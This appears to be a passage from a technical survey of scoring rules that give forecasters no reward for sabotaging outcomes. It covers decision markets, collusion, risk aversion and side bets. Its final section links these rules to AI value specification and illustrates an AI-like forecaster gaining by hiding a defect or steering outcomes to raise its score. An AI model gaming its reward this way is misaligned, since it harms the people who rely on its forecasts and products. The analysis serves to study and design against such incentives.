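**Limiting short positions** addresses the cause of the problem. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studied limits on how far a trader can move the forecast in one turn, but for a different purpose, which was to counter traders who care only about the forecast, such as an assistant professor up for tenure who wants a market to predict many citations for his paper. In the paper's simulations, honest traders usually finished revealing what they knew before the manipulator reached the forecast he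 wanted, so the designer could stop the market at that point.

A limit on downward moves would also make alignment cheaper. If no engineer can lower the forecast by more than 0.05, he never earns more than 0.1 less from an on-time launch than from a late one. A bonus of 0.1 is then enough, and the bonuses for ten engineers total at most 1. But an engineer who knows the launch will be late can only move the forecast from 0.9 to 0.85. In Huang and Shoham's market, a trader can come back for another turn, but here each return would add to his short position, so the limit has to apply to all his moves together. Di and colleagues note that trade limits may keep traders from revealing their true beliefs even in markets where they can return.

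The manager could forbid short positions altogether, so that forecasters can only raise the forecast chance of an on-time launch, and she would then need no bonuses. If she starts the forecast at 0 to leave room for every opinion, the market costs her at most 1, however many people take part. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an engineer who reports after someone has reported 1 can't gain from any report, so the mechanism no longer guarantees him an incentive.

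The final forecast is the most optimistic engineer's report, even if a later engineer has better information. If the first engineer says 0.7 and the second has just seen a critical test fail, the second can only pass. He also has no financial reason to look at the tests unless he thinks they might justify a forecast above 0.7. The manager would save money on the market but lose warnings that could give her time to fix the launch.

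## When the forecaster's influence is advice

An outside consultant can affect a launch if the manager follows his advice, even though he can't leave a bug in the code. Suppose she must choose between two suppliers of a part. With the fast supplier, the launch has a 60 percent chance of being on time, and otherwise she will have to cancel it. With the slow supplier, it will certainly be a month late. If she values an on-time launch at 1, a launch a month late at 1/2, and a cancelled launch at 0, her expected utility is 0.6 with the fast supplier and 0.5 with the slow one.

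Under the quadratic rule, the consultant earns an average of 0.76 for an honest forecast about the fast supplier and 1 for an honest forecast about the slow one. At $10,000 per unit, he gains $2,400 by recommending the slow supplier. The manager gets the worse plan, but his forecast of its result is perfect, so nothing in his record would make her suspicious.

### What she can pay an adviser for

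Oesterheld and Conitzer model a designer who always does what the forecaster recommends. She has at least two possible actions, and the forecaster has beliefs about how likely each outcome is under each of them. He recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and she carries it out. She never learns what would have happened under another action, so his payment can't depend on that. A decision scoring rule sets the payment, and it is proper if he can do no better than to recommend the action with the highest expected utility for her and forecast its outcome honestly.

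The quadratic rule fails this test, and the failure gets worse as the forecast has to cover more outcomes. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action makes all outcomes equally likely, while a bad action makes one outcome certain. Recommending the bad action pays twice as much as recommending the best one when there are two outcomes, and a hundred times as much when there are a hundred.

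A proper rule must pay the same for any two actions that are equally good for the designer, for much the same reason that an aligned rule must pay an engineer the same for two equally good sets of probabilities. The designer therefore can't strictly reward any part of the forecast except the expected utility. Suppose the consultant believes that a plan gives even odds of an on-time launch and a cancellation, but he reports a 1/4 chance of each and a 1/2 chance of a month's delay. His report is an even mixture of his true belief and a certain delay. The report, the belief and the certain delay all have an expected utility of 1/2, so an honest forecast of any of them earns the same amount, x.

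If his report were true, it would earn x, which is the average of what it earns when the truth is even odds and what it earns when the truth is a certain delay. Neither amount can be more than x, because an honest report always earns at least as much as a false one, so both must be exactly x. He therefore loses nothing by making the false report. The same argument applies to any false report that has the right expected utility and gives some probability to every outcome he thinks possible.

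Two further results show that, apart from some extreme cases, the payment must be the same for outcomes the designer values equally, and for any given report it must be a constant plus a fixed, nonnegative multiple of her realized utility. If the multiple were negative, the consultant would want to recommend the designer's worst option.

### Shares at a rising price

A forecaster paid this way effectively owns shares in the designer's project. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper decision scoring rule amounts to giving the forecaster such shares or selling them to him at a price that rises as he buys more.

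Suppose the manager offers the consultant five shares. Each pays $1,000 if the launch is on time, $500 if it is a month late and nothing if she cancels it. The shares cost $100, $300, $500, $700 and $900, in that order. He keeps buying as long as the next share costs less than he expects it to pay.

| Shares bought | Total price | Net payment if on time | If a month late | If cancelled | He buys this many if he expects her utility to be |
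|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | below 0.1 |
| 1 | $100 | $900 | $400 | −$100 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| 2 | $400 | $1,600 | $600 | −$400 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | $900 | $2,100 | $600 | −$900 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 4 | $1,600 | $2,400 | $400 | −$1,600 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 5 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 | −$2,500 | above 0.9 |

If he recommends the fast supplier, each share is worth $600 to him, so he buys three and expects a profit of $900. If he recommends the slow one, he can expect at most $600. He therefore recommends the fast supplier, which is the better advice, and the manager learns from the number of shares he buys that her expected utility is between 0.5 and 0.7. Smaller shares at more closely spaced prices would narrow this range. She can also pay him a fixed fee of $2,500 so that he never owes her money.

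If every plan has an expected utility below 0.1, the consultant buys nothing and has no reason to care which one she follows. Giving him one free share at the start solves this, because he then strictly prefers better plans, even when all of them are bad.

The price has to rise with each share for the forecaster's purchases to be informative. If the manager sold the same five shares in the opposite order, from $900 down, he would buy all five if he expected her utility to be above 0.5 and none if he expected it to be below, so she would learn only which side of 0.5 his estimate was on.

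The prices also can't depend on what he recommends. Suppose she halves them when he recommends the slow supplier, because she thinks a share in that plan is worth less. He could then buy all five for $1,250 and expect to receive $2,500, so he would expect to make $1,250 by recommending the slow supplier, but only $900 by recommending the fast one.

If the designer has private evidence, such as a customer survey, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the forecaster recommend an action for each possible result, and they let him buy shares that pay only if a particular result comes up. Suppose his purchases raise the price of the shares for a favorable survey to 42 cents per dollar of utility. He also buys contracts that pay a dollar if the survey is favorable, until they cost 60 cents. The designer can divide 0.42 by 0.60 to find that he expects her utility to be 0.7 if the survey is favorable.

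### The same family of rules

These are the aligned rules for an engineer who can bring about any shift in the outcome probabilities. The payment, g(m) + g′(m)(u_i − m), equals the return from g′(m) shares bought for a total of m·g′(m) − g(m). Because g is convex, the forecaster buys more shares, at rising prices, when he expects a better result. Because g never decreases, he never holds a negative number of shares. As the manager makes the shares in the table smaller and more numerous, the expected payment approaches $2,500 × m², which is the curve g(m) = m² on a smaller scale.

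The two models lead to the same rules because the designer is ignorant in the same way in both. She doesn't know what her actions would lead to, so the consultant might be choosing between any two sets of probabilities, just as an unrestricted engineer might. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules of Shi and colleagues as similar in spirit to its own rules for recommendations. It points out that its experts can affect the future only by influencing the decision maker.

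The designer herself acts on the consultant's advice, so she knows which plan she is following and can refuse one that looks reckless. By contrast, she may never find out that an engineer held up a review. The consultant's influence also ends when he reports, while the engineer can still act after reporting.

A flat fee is aligned in both settings but works much better with the engineer than with the consultant. An indifferent engineer will probably do his job, because sabotage takes effort and could get him fired. The consultant has to recommend something, and recommending the worse supplier takes no more effort than recommending the better one. He therefore needs a reason to give good advice, and a small reward for bad advice could be enough to sway him.

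Chen and colleagues show that the designer can reliably get the recommendation she prefers exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent her preferences. Expected utility meets this condition because it is linear and therefore convex. The condition fails for a manager who would rather toss a coin between two teams than favor either one, because a convex function can't give a mixture a higher value than both of its parts.

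If the function is strictly convex, she can also get an honest forecast of every probability. Such a function would suit a manager who values predictability, perhaps because she has to hire staff months ahead, since the consultant would also prefer predictable plans.

### Asking about every option

Instead of asking for a recommendation, the manager could ask what would happen under each option and then choose for herself. Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose in 1999. Each option has its own prediction market, and all trades in the markets for options not taken are cancelled. Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, showed that such markets give forecasters a reason to lie.

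Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from that paper. One option has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent, and the designer takes whichever has the higher forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75. If he says the better option has a 20 percent chance, she takes the other one and his expected score rises to 0.81. His lie halves her chance of success, and it goes undetected because she never tries the better option.

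Othman and Sandholm proved that if the designer always takes the option with the best forecast, no payment can strictly reward honesty about every option. At best, the forecaster leads her to the best option and is honest about that one. As Della Penna notes, they also proved that rules that treat success and failure symmetrically, such as the plain quadratic, can't achieve even this.

Their own rule pays 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, where p is the forecast for the chosen option. This is the quadratic rule with an outcome bonus of 1, minus a constant. The same bonus that stops an engineer from delaying a launch therefore stops a consultant from steering the manager toward a likely failure. In the example, the consultant now earns 0.25 by being honest and 0.06 by lying.

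In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) extended this rule to any number of outcomes by replacing p with the designer's expected utility. They say that an honest forecast for the chosen option still earns strictly more on average than any other, but this can't hold with three or more outcomes. If the designer values a month's delay halfway between success and cancellation, a forecaster who is certain of the delay could report even odds of success and cancellation and be paid the same on average.

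### Letting chance decide

The designer can get honest forecasts for every option if she gives each one some chance of being chosen. In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, she draws an option at random and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of drawing it. If the option had a 10 percent chance, his score is multiplied by ten. On average, he scores the same as if she had tested all his forecasts.

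They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will concentrate on those. Dividing each score by the question's chance of being graded makes every question equally worth answering.

In their main example, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert in the market agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar and pays him for correcting the solar forecast. The table compares this with a company that takes the favored option 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The amounts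 use their version of the quadratic rule, which pays twice as much for the same improvement.

| What the expert does | Company always takes the favored option | Company takes it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly on both | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Corrects solar and calls wind hopeless | 0.22 | −0.10 |

In such a market, the company must give every option some chance of being tested, because an expert has no reason to be accurate about an option that will never be tested. The company can choose these chances after seeing the final forecasts, as long as they are all above zero and the experts expect them to be.

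Randomizing without adjusting the scores properly can make things worse. Chen and Kash describe a market in which the chance of taking an option is proportional to its forecast. A trader who agrees with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7 gains slightly by changing both to 0.75, and nobody who shares his beliefs then has a reason to change them back.

The scheme does the company little harm on average, since taking solar a tenth of the time lowers its chance of a profit by less than one percentage point. But individual payments can be very large, and Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that they vary more as the chance of choosing a bad option shrinks. At $10,000 per unit, the honest expert expects to earn about $2,200. If the company draws solar, he wins or loses about $67,000, and if solar had only a 1 percent chance, he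 would win or lose about $667,000. The company also has to convince him that it would really carry out a plan it believes to be bad, which a hospital could hardly promise to do with a dangerous operation.

Randomizing also doesn't protect against sabotage. The expert who lowered the solar forecast gains $67,000 if solar loses money and loses $67,000 if it makes a profit. If he can influence the project after the draw, he has $133,000 to gain from its failure. A payment in shares protects the designer against both kinds of influence, because it never rewards the expert for a worse result, whether he causes it through his advice or by sabotaging the project.

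Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery by scoring forecasts against a private signal about a plan instead of the plan's outcome. Suppose the manager has such a signal, such as the result of a small trial. She asks the experts to forecast it and then takes whichever plan looks best. The signal is already fixed, so the experts gain nothing by steering her decision or sabotaging the plan later. If she has no signal, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest paying one adviser a share of the profit to reveal his, and asking the others to forecast it. The adviser must not collude with them.

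But a noisy signal weakens the reward for information. In the simulations, each signal matches the true outcome two thirds of the time. If test results would move an engineer's belief about the launch to 0.2 or 0.8, they would move his forecast of the signal only to 0.4 or 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, reading the results would then be worth 0.01 to him instead of 0.09, so the manager would have to multiply the payments by nine to restore his incentive. She also can't use the signal to reward news about anything that happened after she received it.

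### Several advisers

A market in which each consultant revises the last report brings back the reward for bad advice. Suppose the curve is g(m) = m² and the previous report implied an expected utility of 0.8. A consultant who brings about an expected utility of m expects to earn (m − 0.8)². He would expect to earn 0.04 by recommending the fast supplier, which gives an expected utility of 0.6, and 0.09 by recommending the slow one, which gives 0.5. He has in effect sold shares in the project, so he gains if it does worse.

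A trader may also exaggerate to get his correction tested. In an example from Othman and Sandholm that Chen and Kash discuss, a trader believes that two options have success chances of 0.8 and 0.75, while the market forecasts are 0.8 and 0.3. If he corrects the second forecast to 0.75, the designer still takes the first option, so his correction goes untested and he earns nothing. If he raises it to 0.81, she takes the second option, and he expects to earn (0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.75 − 0.81)², or about 0.20. Later traders who share his beliefs have no reason to correct him. Chen and Kash observe that a trader would have no such reason to lie if he were sure the market would eventually reach the right forecasts, but in this example he has grounds to doubt that it will.

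Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in general, each expert's payment must be a proper decision scoring rule, whatever the other experts are paid. This means no expert can profit from the project's failure, so a mechanism that sells shares must not allow short-selling.

The proof assumes that the other experts' reports never settle which action is best, so each expert might still hold any belief about it. In one of the paper's examples, though, an expert sometimes knows the best action for certain. The designer then follows his advice, and she can safely use the quadratic rule to pay a second expert to forecast the result, because the second expert cannot change her decision.

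The restriction also limits how the manager can reward useful advice. An ordinary prediction market pays the most to whoever moves the forecast furthest toward the truth. Under a proper decision scoring rule, a consultant who persuades her to switch to the fast supplier expects to earn no more than one who agrees with her choice of it, if their evidence implies the same expected utilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the reward in advance, by offering more shares to experts whose information she would pay more to have. An expert whose information has no value to her could get nothing.

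Chen and Kash consider paying each trader the score of his own report, without subtracting the score of the previous report. This restores the incentive to report honestly for a trader whose report decides the action, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of traders paid this way, as it does when the designer guards against sabotage. They suggest making the offer only occasionally, for example to one randomly chosen trader a day.

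### Adding a small payment for accuracy

A manager who pays in shares learns only what she can expect overall, but she may also need to know how likely a cancellation is. If she knows that any two of her options differ in expected utility by more than Δ, she can use Boeken and colleagues' method of adding a small accuracy score. Their formula pays

U + Δ·S′,

where U is her realized utility and S′ is a strictly proper score for the chosen option, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

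Suppose she knows that the two suppliers differ by more than 0.05, and she scores the consultant by her utility plus one twentieth of the quadratic rule. He expects 0.638 for recommending the fast supplier and 0.55 for the slow one, so he recommends the fast one. He also has an incentive to forecast all three outcomes honestly, but it is weak. If he believes the chances of on time, late and cancelled are 0.6, 0 and 0.4 but reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, he loses only $15.

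This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's result, which requires that two options can be tied or nearly tied. Assuming a gap between options suits advice better than sabotage. A manager often chooses from a short list of very different plans. Boeken and colleagues mention a risky operation and a bold marketing campaign. But an engineer sabotaging a launch can delay it by a day or an hour, so there is no minimum gap between his options.

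When she can observe the result of a plan more than once, Boeken and colleagues offer another method, which charges the forecaster only for the error in his forecast and not for how unpredictable the plan is. Suppose the manager tries the chosen part in two factories, and the trials are independent with the same chance of success, p. If the consultant forecast a chance f, their formula charges him

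(y_1 − f)(y_2 − f),

where each y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On average this charge is exactly (p − f)². An honest consultant therefore expects to pay nothing under either plan, and he has no reason to prefer the more predictable one. He also has no reason to prefer the better one, so she would still want to give him a share.

An engineer who controls each trial separately can defeat this method. If he forecasts 0.5 and then makes one trial succeed and the other fail, the charge is −0.25, so the manager has to pay him.

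To use any detailed forecast, the manager also has to decide which outcomes to ask about. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a company choosing between its old software and a new version. The possible results are exceeding the target, meeting it, a minor failure and a major failure, with utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0. With all four listed, the old software has an expected utility of 7.60 and the new version 7.45. If the company combines the two good results and the two failures, valuing each pair at its midpoint, the figures become 7.40 and 7.75. It then installs the new version, which has four times the old software's chance of a major failure.

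The forecaster may know which distinctions matter, but Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can in general give a single forecaster a strict incentive to provide the simplest list that is detailed enough. A forecast that lumps everything together looks the same whether or not the missing details would have changed the decision. They show that a second forecaster can solve this problem if rewarded for adding a distinction that changes the decision. A manager who simply follows a recommendation and pays for it in shares doesn't need the list, because she only has to value the result she gets.

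## What the payment rule cannot control in the forecaster

A principal-aligned rule removes the engineer's incentive to delay the launch for the sake of his forecasting pay, but he may still have other reasons to delay it. The guarantee assumes that he cares only about his average payment from the rule, has no other stake in the launch, acts alone and finds every action equally easy, and few engineers meet all these conditions.

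### Outside stakes

Suppose the manager will book an advertising campaign if the chance of an on-time launch is at least 0.4. She pays the engineer under the aligned rule G(p) = 1 + p², which is the quadratic rule with a bonus of 1 for an on-time launch. He values a campaign at $5,000 if the launch is on time, because it would help his career, and at −$1,000 if the launch is late, because it would embarrass him. If he believes the chance of an on-time launch is 0.3, he expects the campaign to be worth $800 to him. Reporting 0.4 lowers his expected payment by only $100, so he exaggerates, and she books a campaign she should have skipped.

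Boutilier solves this with a compensation function, a payment that adds up with the expert's own interest to a proper rule. Let b(i, d) be what outcome i is worth to the expert when the designer makes decision d, and let d(r) be her decision after report r. She pays

C(r, i) = S(r, i) − b(i, d(r)),

where S is any proper rule. The expert gets C from her and b from the decision, so his total is S(r, i) and honesty is his best choice. In the example, if she books the campaign, she deducts $5,000 from his pay for an on-time launch and adds $1,000 for a late one. Exaggerating then loses him $100. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation function has this form. His experts can't affect the outcome, but the same subtraction works for an engineer who can, because an aligned S makes his total aligned too.

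The expert might still prefer to stay silent and hope for the decision he likes. To prevent this, G(p) must be at least as high as the payoff he expects from his favorite decision, whatever his belief. The cheapest such rule pays only when the designer's decision differs from the expert's favorite. The engineer wants the campaign whenever he puts the chance of an on-time launch above one in six. For reports between one in six and 0.4, the manager would skip the campaign but pay him as if she had booked it, $5,000 for an on-time launch and −$1,000 for a late one. She would pay nothing for other reports. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, so he has no incentive to report his exact belief.

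The designer has to know how much each decision is worth to the expert in each outcome. Boutilier shows that if the designer knows each value only to within a range of width δ, the expert can gain at most 2δ by lying. He can gain this much when she overestimates his interest in one decision and underestimates his interest in the other. If she takes every estimate from the same point in its range, such as the midpoint, the limit falls to δ.

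Under the quadratic rule, the largest misstatement that could benefit the engineer grows with the square root of the designer's uncertainty about his interests. If she uses midpoint estimates, he would misstate his forecast by at most 0.20 when she knows his interests to within $400, and by at most 0.40 when she knows them to within $1,600. If the campaign earns her $6,000 when the launch is on time and loses her $4,000 when it is late, those misstatements could cost her up to $2,000 and $4,000, respectively. With several experts, Boutilier sees no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number, even if they all have the same interests.

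A stake in the outcome itself doesn't change the engineer's forecast, but it can give him a reason to delay the launch. If a rival firm promises him $4,000 for a late launch, he collects it whatever he reports, so he still forecasts honestly. But his expected total is now 1 + p² + 0.4(1 − p), which falls as p rises from 0 to 0.2. At a belief of 0.1, he expects 1.37 if he leaves the launch alone and 1.40 if he makes it late. The manager can fix this by raising the bonus to 1.4. She doesn't need to know the exact size of the bribe, because a bonus that covers the largest stake she thinks possible also covers any smaller one. With three outcomes, a rule aligned against every shift doesn't allow this kind of overcompensation, so she would have to offset his stake in each outcome exactly.

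### When work has a cost

Effort can also give the engineer a reason to do something other than what the rule rewards. In each round of Di and colleagues' model, first Alice and then Bob chooses whether to work hard or loaf on their project and revises the market's forecast of its success. The chance of success is the share of rounds in which they work hard, with weight ν on Alice's effort and 1 − ν on Bob's. Each of them gains or loses α for a round of hard work.

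With two rounds, the market leaves effort unchanged and reports honest if

α > max{ν²/2, (1 − ν)²/2}.

The model also caps α at 2, and when work is costly the proof requires ν to be below 1/3. The model's version of the quadratic rule pays an average of 2x² for correcting a forecast that is off by x. One round of Bob's effort changes the chance of success by (1 − ν)/2, so the first forecaster to report that change would earn (1 − ν)²/2. Work has to cost or pay more than this threshold for the market not to matter. If Alice and Bob have equal influence and work is rewarded, the threshold is 0.125, or $625 per round on the payment scale of the launch example.

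| Hard work | What the employees do | Last forecast | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings a large enough reward | Both always work | 1 | 1 |
| Has a large enough cost | Both always loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Has no cost or reward | Alice loafs and Bob works | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The last row is an example where they have equal influence and the forecast starts at 0.75. The second row counts as a success for the market because the employees would have loafed without it and their forecasts are honest. A manager would be unlikely to call it a success, since the project is certain to fail.

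The effort an action takes can therefore help or hurt the manager. Under the plain quadratic rule, an engineer who believes 0.3 gains $2,100 by making the launch late, but he won't do it if avoiding the trouble of hiding the sabotage is worth $2,500 to him. Under the aligned rule, suppose the chance of an on-time launch will fall from 0.3 to 0.2 unless he keeps working evenings, which would lower his expected payment by $500. If he values his evenings at $800, he stops working them, and the launch suffers even though the rule never rewarded him for harming it. Raising the bonus from 1 to 1.3 would be just enough to keep him working, but the manager would need to know how much he values his evenings.

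Di and colleagues extend the result for rewarded work to four rounds but don't find the exact threshold. Their simulations of longer projects were inconclusive. Each employee in the model also assumes that the other doesn't plan ahead. Colleagues who work together every week would probably learn that this is wrong.

### Two traders who decide the result

A forecaster may also work with a partner. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, studies a market whose traders decide the outcome by voting. Its model fits an earlier experiment in which students traded on the ratings they gave their instructors.

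Alice and Bob each get a private hint about the instructor. The forecast starts at 0.5, and each can trade once, with Alice going first. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the market pays according to the average vote. Alice always trades, but Bob may not. If he doesn't, he votes honestly.

When Bob is likely enough to trade, he and Alice collude without having to talk. Under the quadratic rule, Alice might lower the forecast to 0.25. Bob can then infer that she will vote 0, since she now profits from a low average. If he votes 0 too, the average is 0, and he earns 0.25² = 0.0625 by moving the forecast there. If he votes 1, the average is 0.5, and he earns (0.5 − 0.25)², the same amount. If she had gone below 0.25, he would have earned more by voting 1, so 0.25 is the lowest forecast at which he is still willing to vote with her. Under the logarithmic rule, the limit is 0.2. They can also collude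 upward, with limits of 0.75 under the quadratic rule and 0.8 under the logarithmic rule.

Together they earn the market's maximum payout. Alice gets 75 percent of it under the quadratic rule and 68 percent under the logarithmic rule. The final forecast is perfectly accurate but contains almost no information about the instructor.

When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice instead reports the average vote she expects, which reveals her hint if that hint is informative about Bob's. In one case under the quadratic rule, she thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob's hint is favorable, and she colludes unless the chance that he stays out is above about 95 percent. Colluding costs her little if he does stay out, because she sets the forecast at 0.75, not far from her honest report of about 0.86.

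Principal alignment helps against this kind of cooperation when the designer prefers one outcome. If the manager gives each engineer a separate aligned contract, making an on-time launch less likely never raises any engineer's expected payment. Their total expected payment doesn't rise either, so they can't profit from sabotage even if they share the money.

Forecasters can still overcharge the manager in a market where each bonus depends on the previous report. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and two engineers both believe 0.3. If both report honestly, they expect to earn a total of 0.52. If the first reports 1 and the second corrects the forecast to 0.3, the second engineer's bonus rises from 0.6 to 2, and their expected total rises to 0.94. The manager gets the same final forecast for an expected $4,200 more. Charging each forecaster an entry fee equal to the square of the previous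 report removes this gain.

Alignment does not help with the instructor ratings. A university wants them to reflect the teaching, so it has no preferred rating and cannot safely reward students for pushing the ratings in any direction.

### Aversion to risk

So far we have assumed that the engineer cares only about his average payment. Many people would accept a lower average for a more certain amount, and this changes what they report. If the engineer reports r, the aligned rule pays him 2r more for an on-time launch than for a late one, so only a report of 0 makes his payment certain. A risk-averse engineer therefore understates the chance of launching on time.

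Suppose the forecaster values a payment by its square root, so $40,000 is worth only twice as much to him as $10,000. The table shows what he reports.

| Belief | Report under the plain quadratic rule | Report under the aligned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

A forecaster who wants safer pay shades his report toward 0.5, where the plain rule pays the same in both outcomes. The bonus that protects the manager from sabotage moves the safe report to 0, a forecast of certain lateness. *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences* (Chambers, Healy and Lambert, 2019) shows that such forecasters generally trade off their belief against the point where G is lowest. A forecaster who cared only about the worst case would ignore his belief and report that point, so under the aligned rule he would always report 0.

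In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2010) prove that a risk-averse forecaster who will receive a bonus if an event happens reports a lower probability for it. They tested this with bets on the roll of two ten-sided dice. Subjects who had a stake in an event reported significantly lower probabilities for it. Paying more for accuracy made reports more biased. Hypothetical payments produced less bias but noisier answers.

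With two outcomes, risk aversion distorts the forecast but does not weaken the protection against sabotage, because an on-time launch never pays the engineer less than a late one, whatever he reports. With three outcomes, the protection can fail too. One example is the aligned rule g(m) = 1 + m², where m is the manager's expected utility and a month's delay gives her a utility of 1/2. For the engineer with square-root utility, even odds of success and cancellation are worth a sure payment of $12,071, while a 95 percent chance of delay and a 5 percent chance of cancellation are worth $12,230. He would therefore swap the first prospect for the second, although this lowers the manager's expected utility from 0.50 to 0.475.

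If the designer knows how the forecaster values money, she can work backward from a report of 0.41 to a belief of 0.5. Chambers and colleagues also give a two-step procedure for some common kinds of risk aversion, in which the forecaster first reveals how risk-averse he is. Alternatively, the designer can pay in lottery tickets, with a higher score giving a better chance at a fixed prize. In theory this restores both honesty and alignment, because the forecaster can only want to win as often as possible. But Chambers and colleagues note that lotteries can do worse than ordinary scoring rules in practice.

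### Side bets

An engineer who can bet on the launch elsewhere can undo the rule's incentives. Suppose he can buy or sell contracts in an outside market at a price that implies a 0.6 chance of an on-time launch, but he believes the chance is 0.3. An honest report under G(p) = 1 + p² pays him $15,100 if the launch is on time and $9,100 if it is late.

He can do better by reporting 0.6, which pays $18,400 if the launch is on time and $6,400 if it is late. He then sells, for $3,600, a promise to pay $6,000 if the launch is on time. This leaves him with $16,000 if it is on time and $10,000 if it is late, in either case $900 more than he would get by reporting honestly. The manager has paid for a forecast that she could have got from the outside market's price. Armantier and Treich prove that when a risk-averse forecaster can bet on the event, his report stays the same over a range of beliefs.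 In their experiment, subjects who bet more on an event gave more biased probabilities for it.

Side bets can also bring back the reward for sabotage. For $4,000, the engineer can buy a contract that pays $10,000 if the launch is late. The payout cancels his bonus for an on-time launch, so he gains $2,100 by making lateness certain, as he did under the plain quadratic rule. With ten contracts he would gain $29,100, and the manager would need a bonus of $110,000 to stop him. If he can keep buying at that price, no fixed bonus is large enough to deter him.

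## Does stating preferences only move the problem of specifying values?

An aligned rule protects the manager by writing her preferences into the engineer's pay. Researchers who want to use forecasting rules on AI systems have a particular reason to distrust that step. A system rewarded for a stated goal may reach it in ways that ignore everything its designer left out, and nobody knows how to write down everything a person cares about. Value specification is the task of stating what one wants precisely enough that a system rewarded for it does what one wants. Forecasting systems seem to avoid this task because they only supply probabilities, and a person decides what to do with them. But if the forecaster's reward has to contain the designer's values, the designer still faces the task when writing the reward.

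The objection is that aligned rules require the designer to specify her utilities u. If the forecaster can bring about any shift, his expected payment has to be g(u·p), which she can't calculate without u. He then gains from whatever raises u·p as she wrote it, so if she overrates an outcome, he has a reason to bring it about. And a designer who could write u without mistakes could reward an AI system for u directly, without a forecast.

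In an online exchange with Oesterheld about an early version of the joint scoring rules, Hudson argued that someone who had the right utility function could skip the predictive models and train an AI to maximize that function. Hudson set aside the question of whether training would actually give the AI that goal.

The mathematics partly supports this, since a plain performance bonus is itself an aligned rule. But the manager couldn't use such a bonus to decide whether to book advertising, so the forecast is still useful to her. The more serious difficulty is that she may get her utilities wrong.

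### Hiding a defect to launch on time

Suppose the engineer gives the launch a 0.3 chance of being on time because he has found a defect he probably can't fix in time. If he hides it, the launch will certainly be on time, and customers will find the defect later. The manager listed only two outcomes, on time and late.

| What he does | Plain quadratic rule | With a bonus of 1 for on time |
|---|---|---|
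| Leaves things alone and reports 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| Hides the defect and reports 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Gain from hiding it | 0.21 | 0.91 |

At $10,000 per unit, hiding the defect earns him $2,100 under the plain rule and $9,100 under the aligned one, G(p) = 1 + p². The $7,000 difference arises because the aligned rule adds a bonus of one unit, and hiding the defect raises his chance of collecting it by 70 percentage points. The bonus stops him from delaying the launch, but it also pays him to ship a bad product.

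The manager could add a third outcome, "on time with a defect", and value it at 0, the same as a late launch. But she can pay less for it only if she learns of the defect before she pays. If she has probability d of learning in time, a launch with a hidden defect is recorded as a success with probability 1 − d. Under any aligned rule that pays more for higher expected utility, the forecaster gains by hiding the defect if d is below 0.7.

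Assigning a lower value to a defective launch helps. If she puts it as far below a late launch as a late launch is below a success, the expected utility on the record falls to 1 − 2d, and d only has to be 0.35. She can make up for weak inspections this way, but only for problems she thought to list.

Small errors in her stated utilities do less damage than the hidden defect. If each stated utility is within ε of the true one, a shift that raises her stated expected utility can lower her true expected utility by at most 2ε. If every stated utility is off by 0.05, for example, she loses at most 0.1. The hidden defect does more damage because the record assigns 1 to a result worth 0, an error as large as her whole scale.

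If she left her preferences out, the forecaster would still care about the result. The plain quadratic rule pays him $2,100 for hiding the defect, and the same amount for making the launch late, because it rewards any result he can be sure of. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that an Ebola forecast can change how people respond, and so how many die. The forecast that saves the most lives may not be the most accurate one, and designers who pay only for accuracy have put accuracy first, perhaps without noticing.

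Even accuracy is easy to misspecify. Sempere and Lawsen consider a platform that rewards a low average squared error and lets forecasters pick their questions. A forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, because his expected squared error would be above 0.09 even if he knew the probability exactly and reported it honestly. The rule is proper for each question he answers, but it rewards him for avoiding the hard ones.

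### How much the designer has to state

The designer needs utilities only for the outcomes in the forecast. For the launch, that means two or three numbers, far less than a complete account of human values. This is a good reply when something besides the payment rule restrains the forecaster. An engineer who fakes a test result risks his job and perhaps a lawsuit, so the manager can leave much out of the rule. She could rely much less on such restraints if the forecaster were an AI system that had learned to care only about its reward.

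The list also grows with the number of questions. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model on 7,076 questions about the news. The sample questions include whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff and whether the Trump administration would suspend its tariffs on Indian imports. To align the reward for such questions, someone would have to decide which result is better, and the model would then receive a higher reward when that result occurred. Most developers would presumably refuse to do this for an election.

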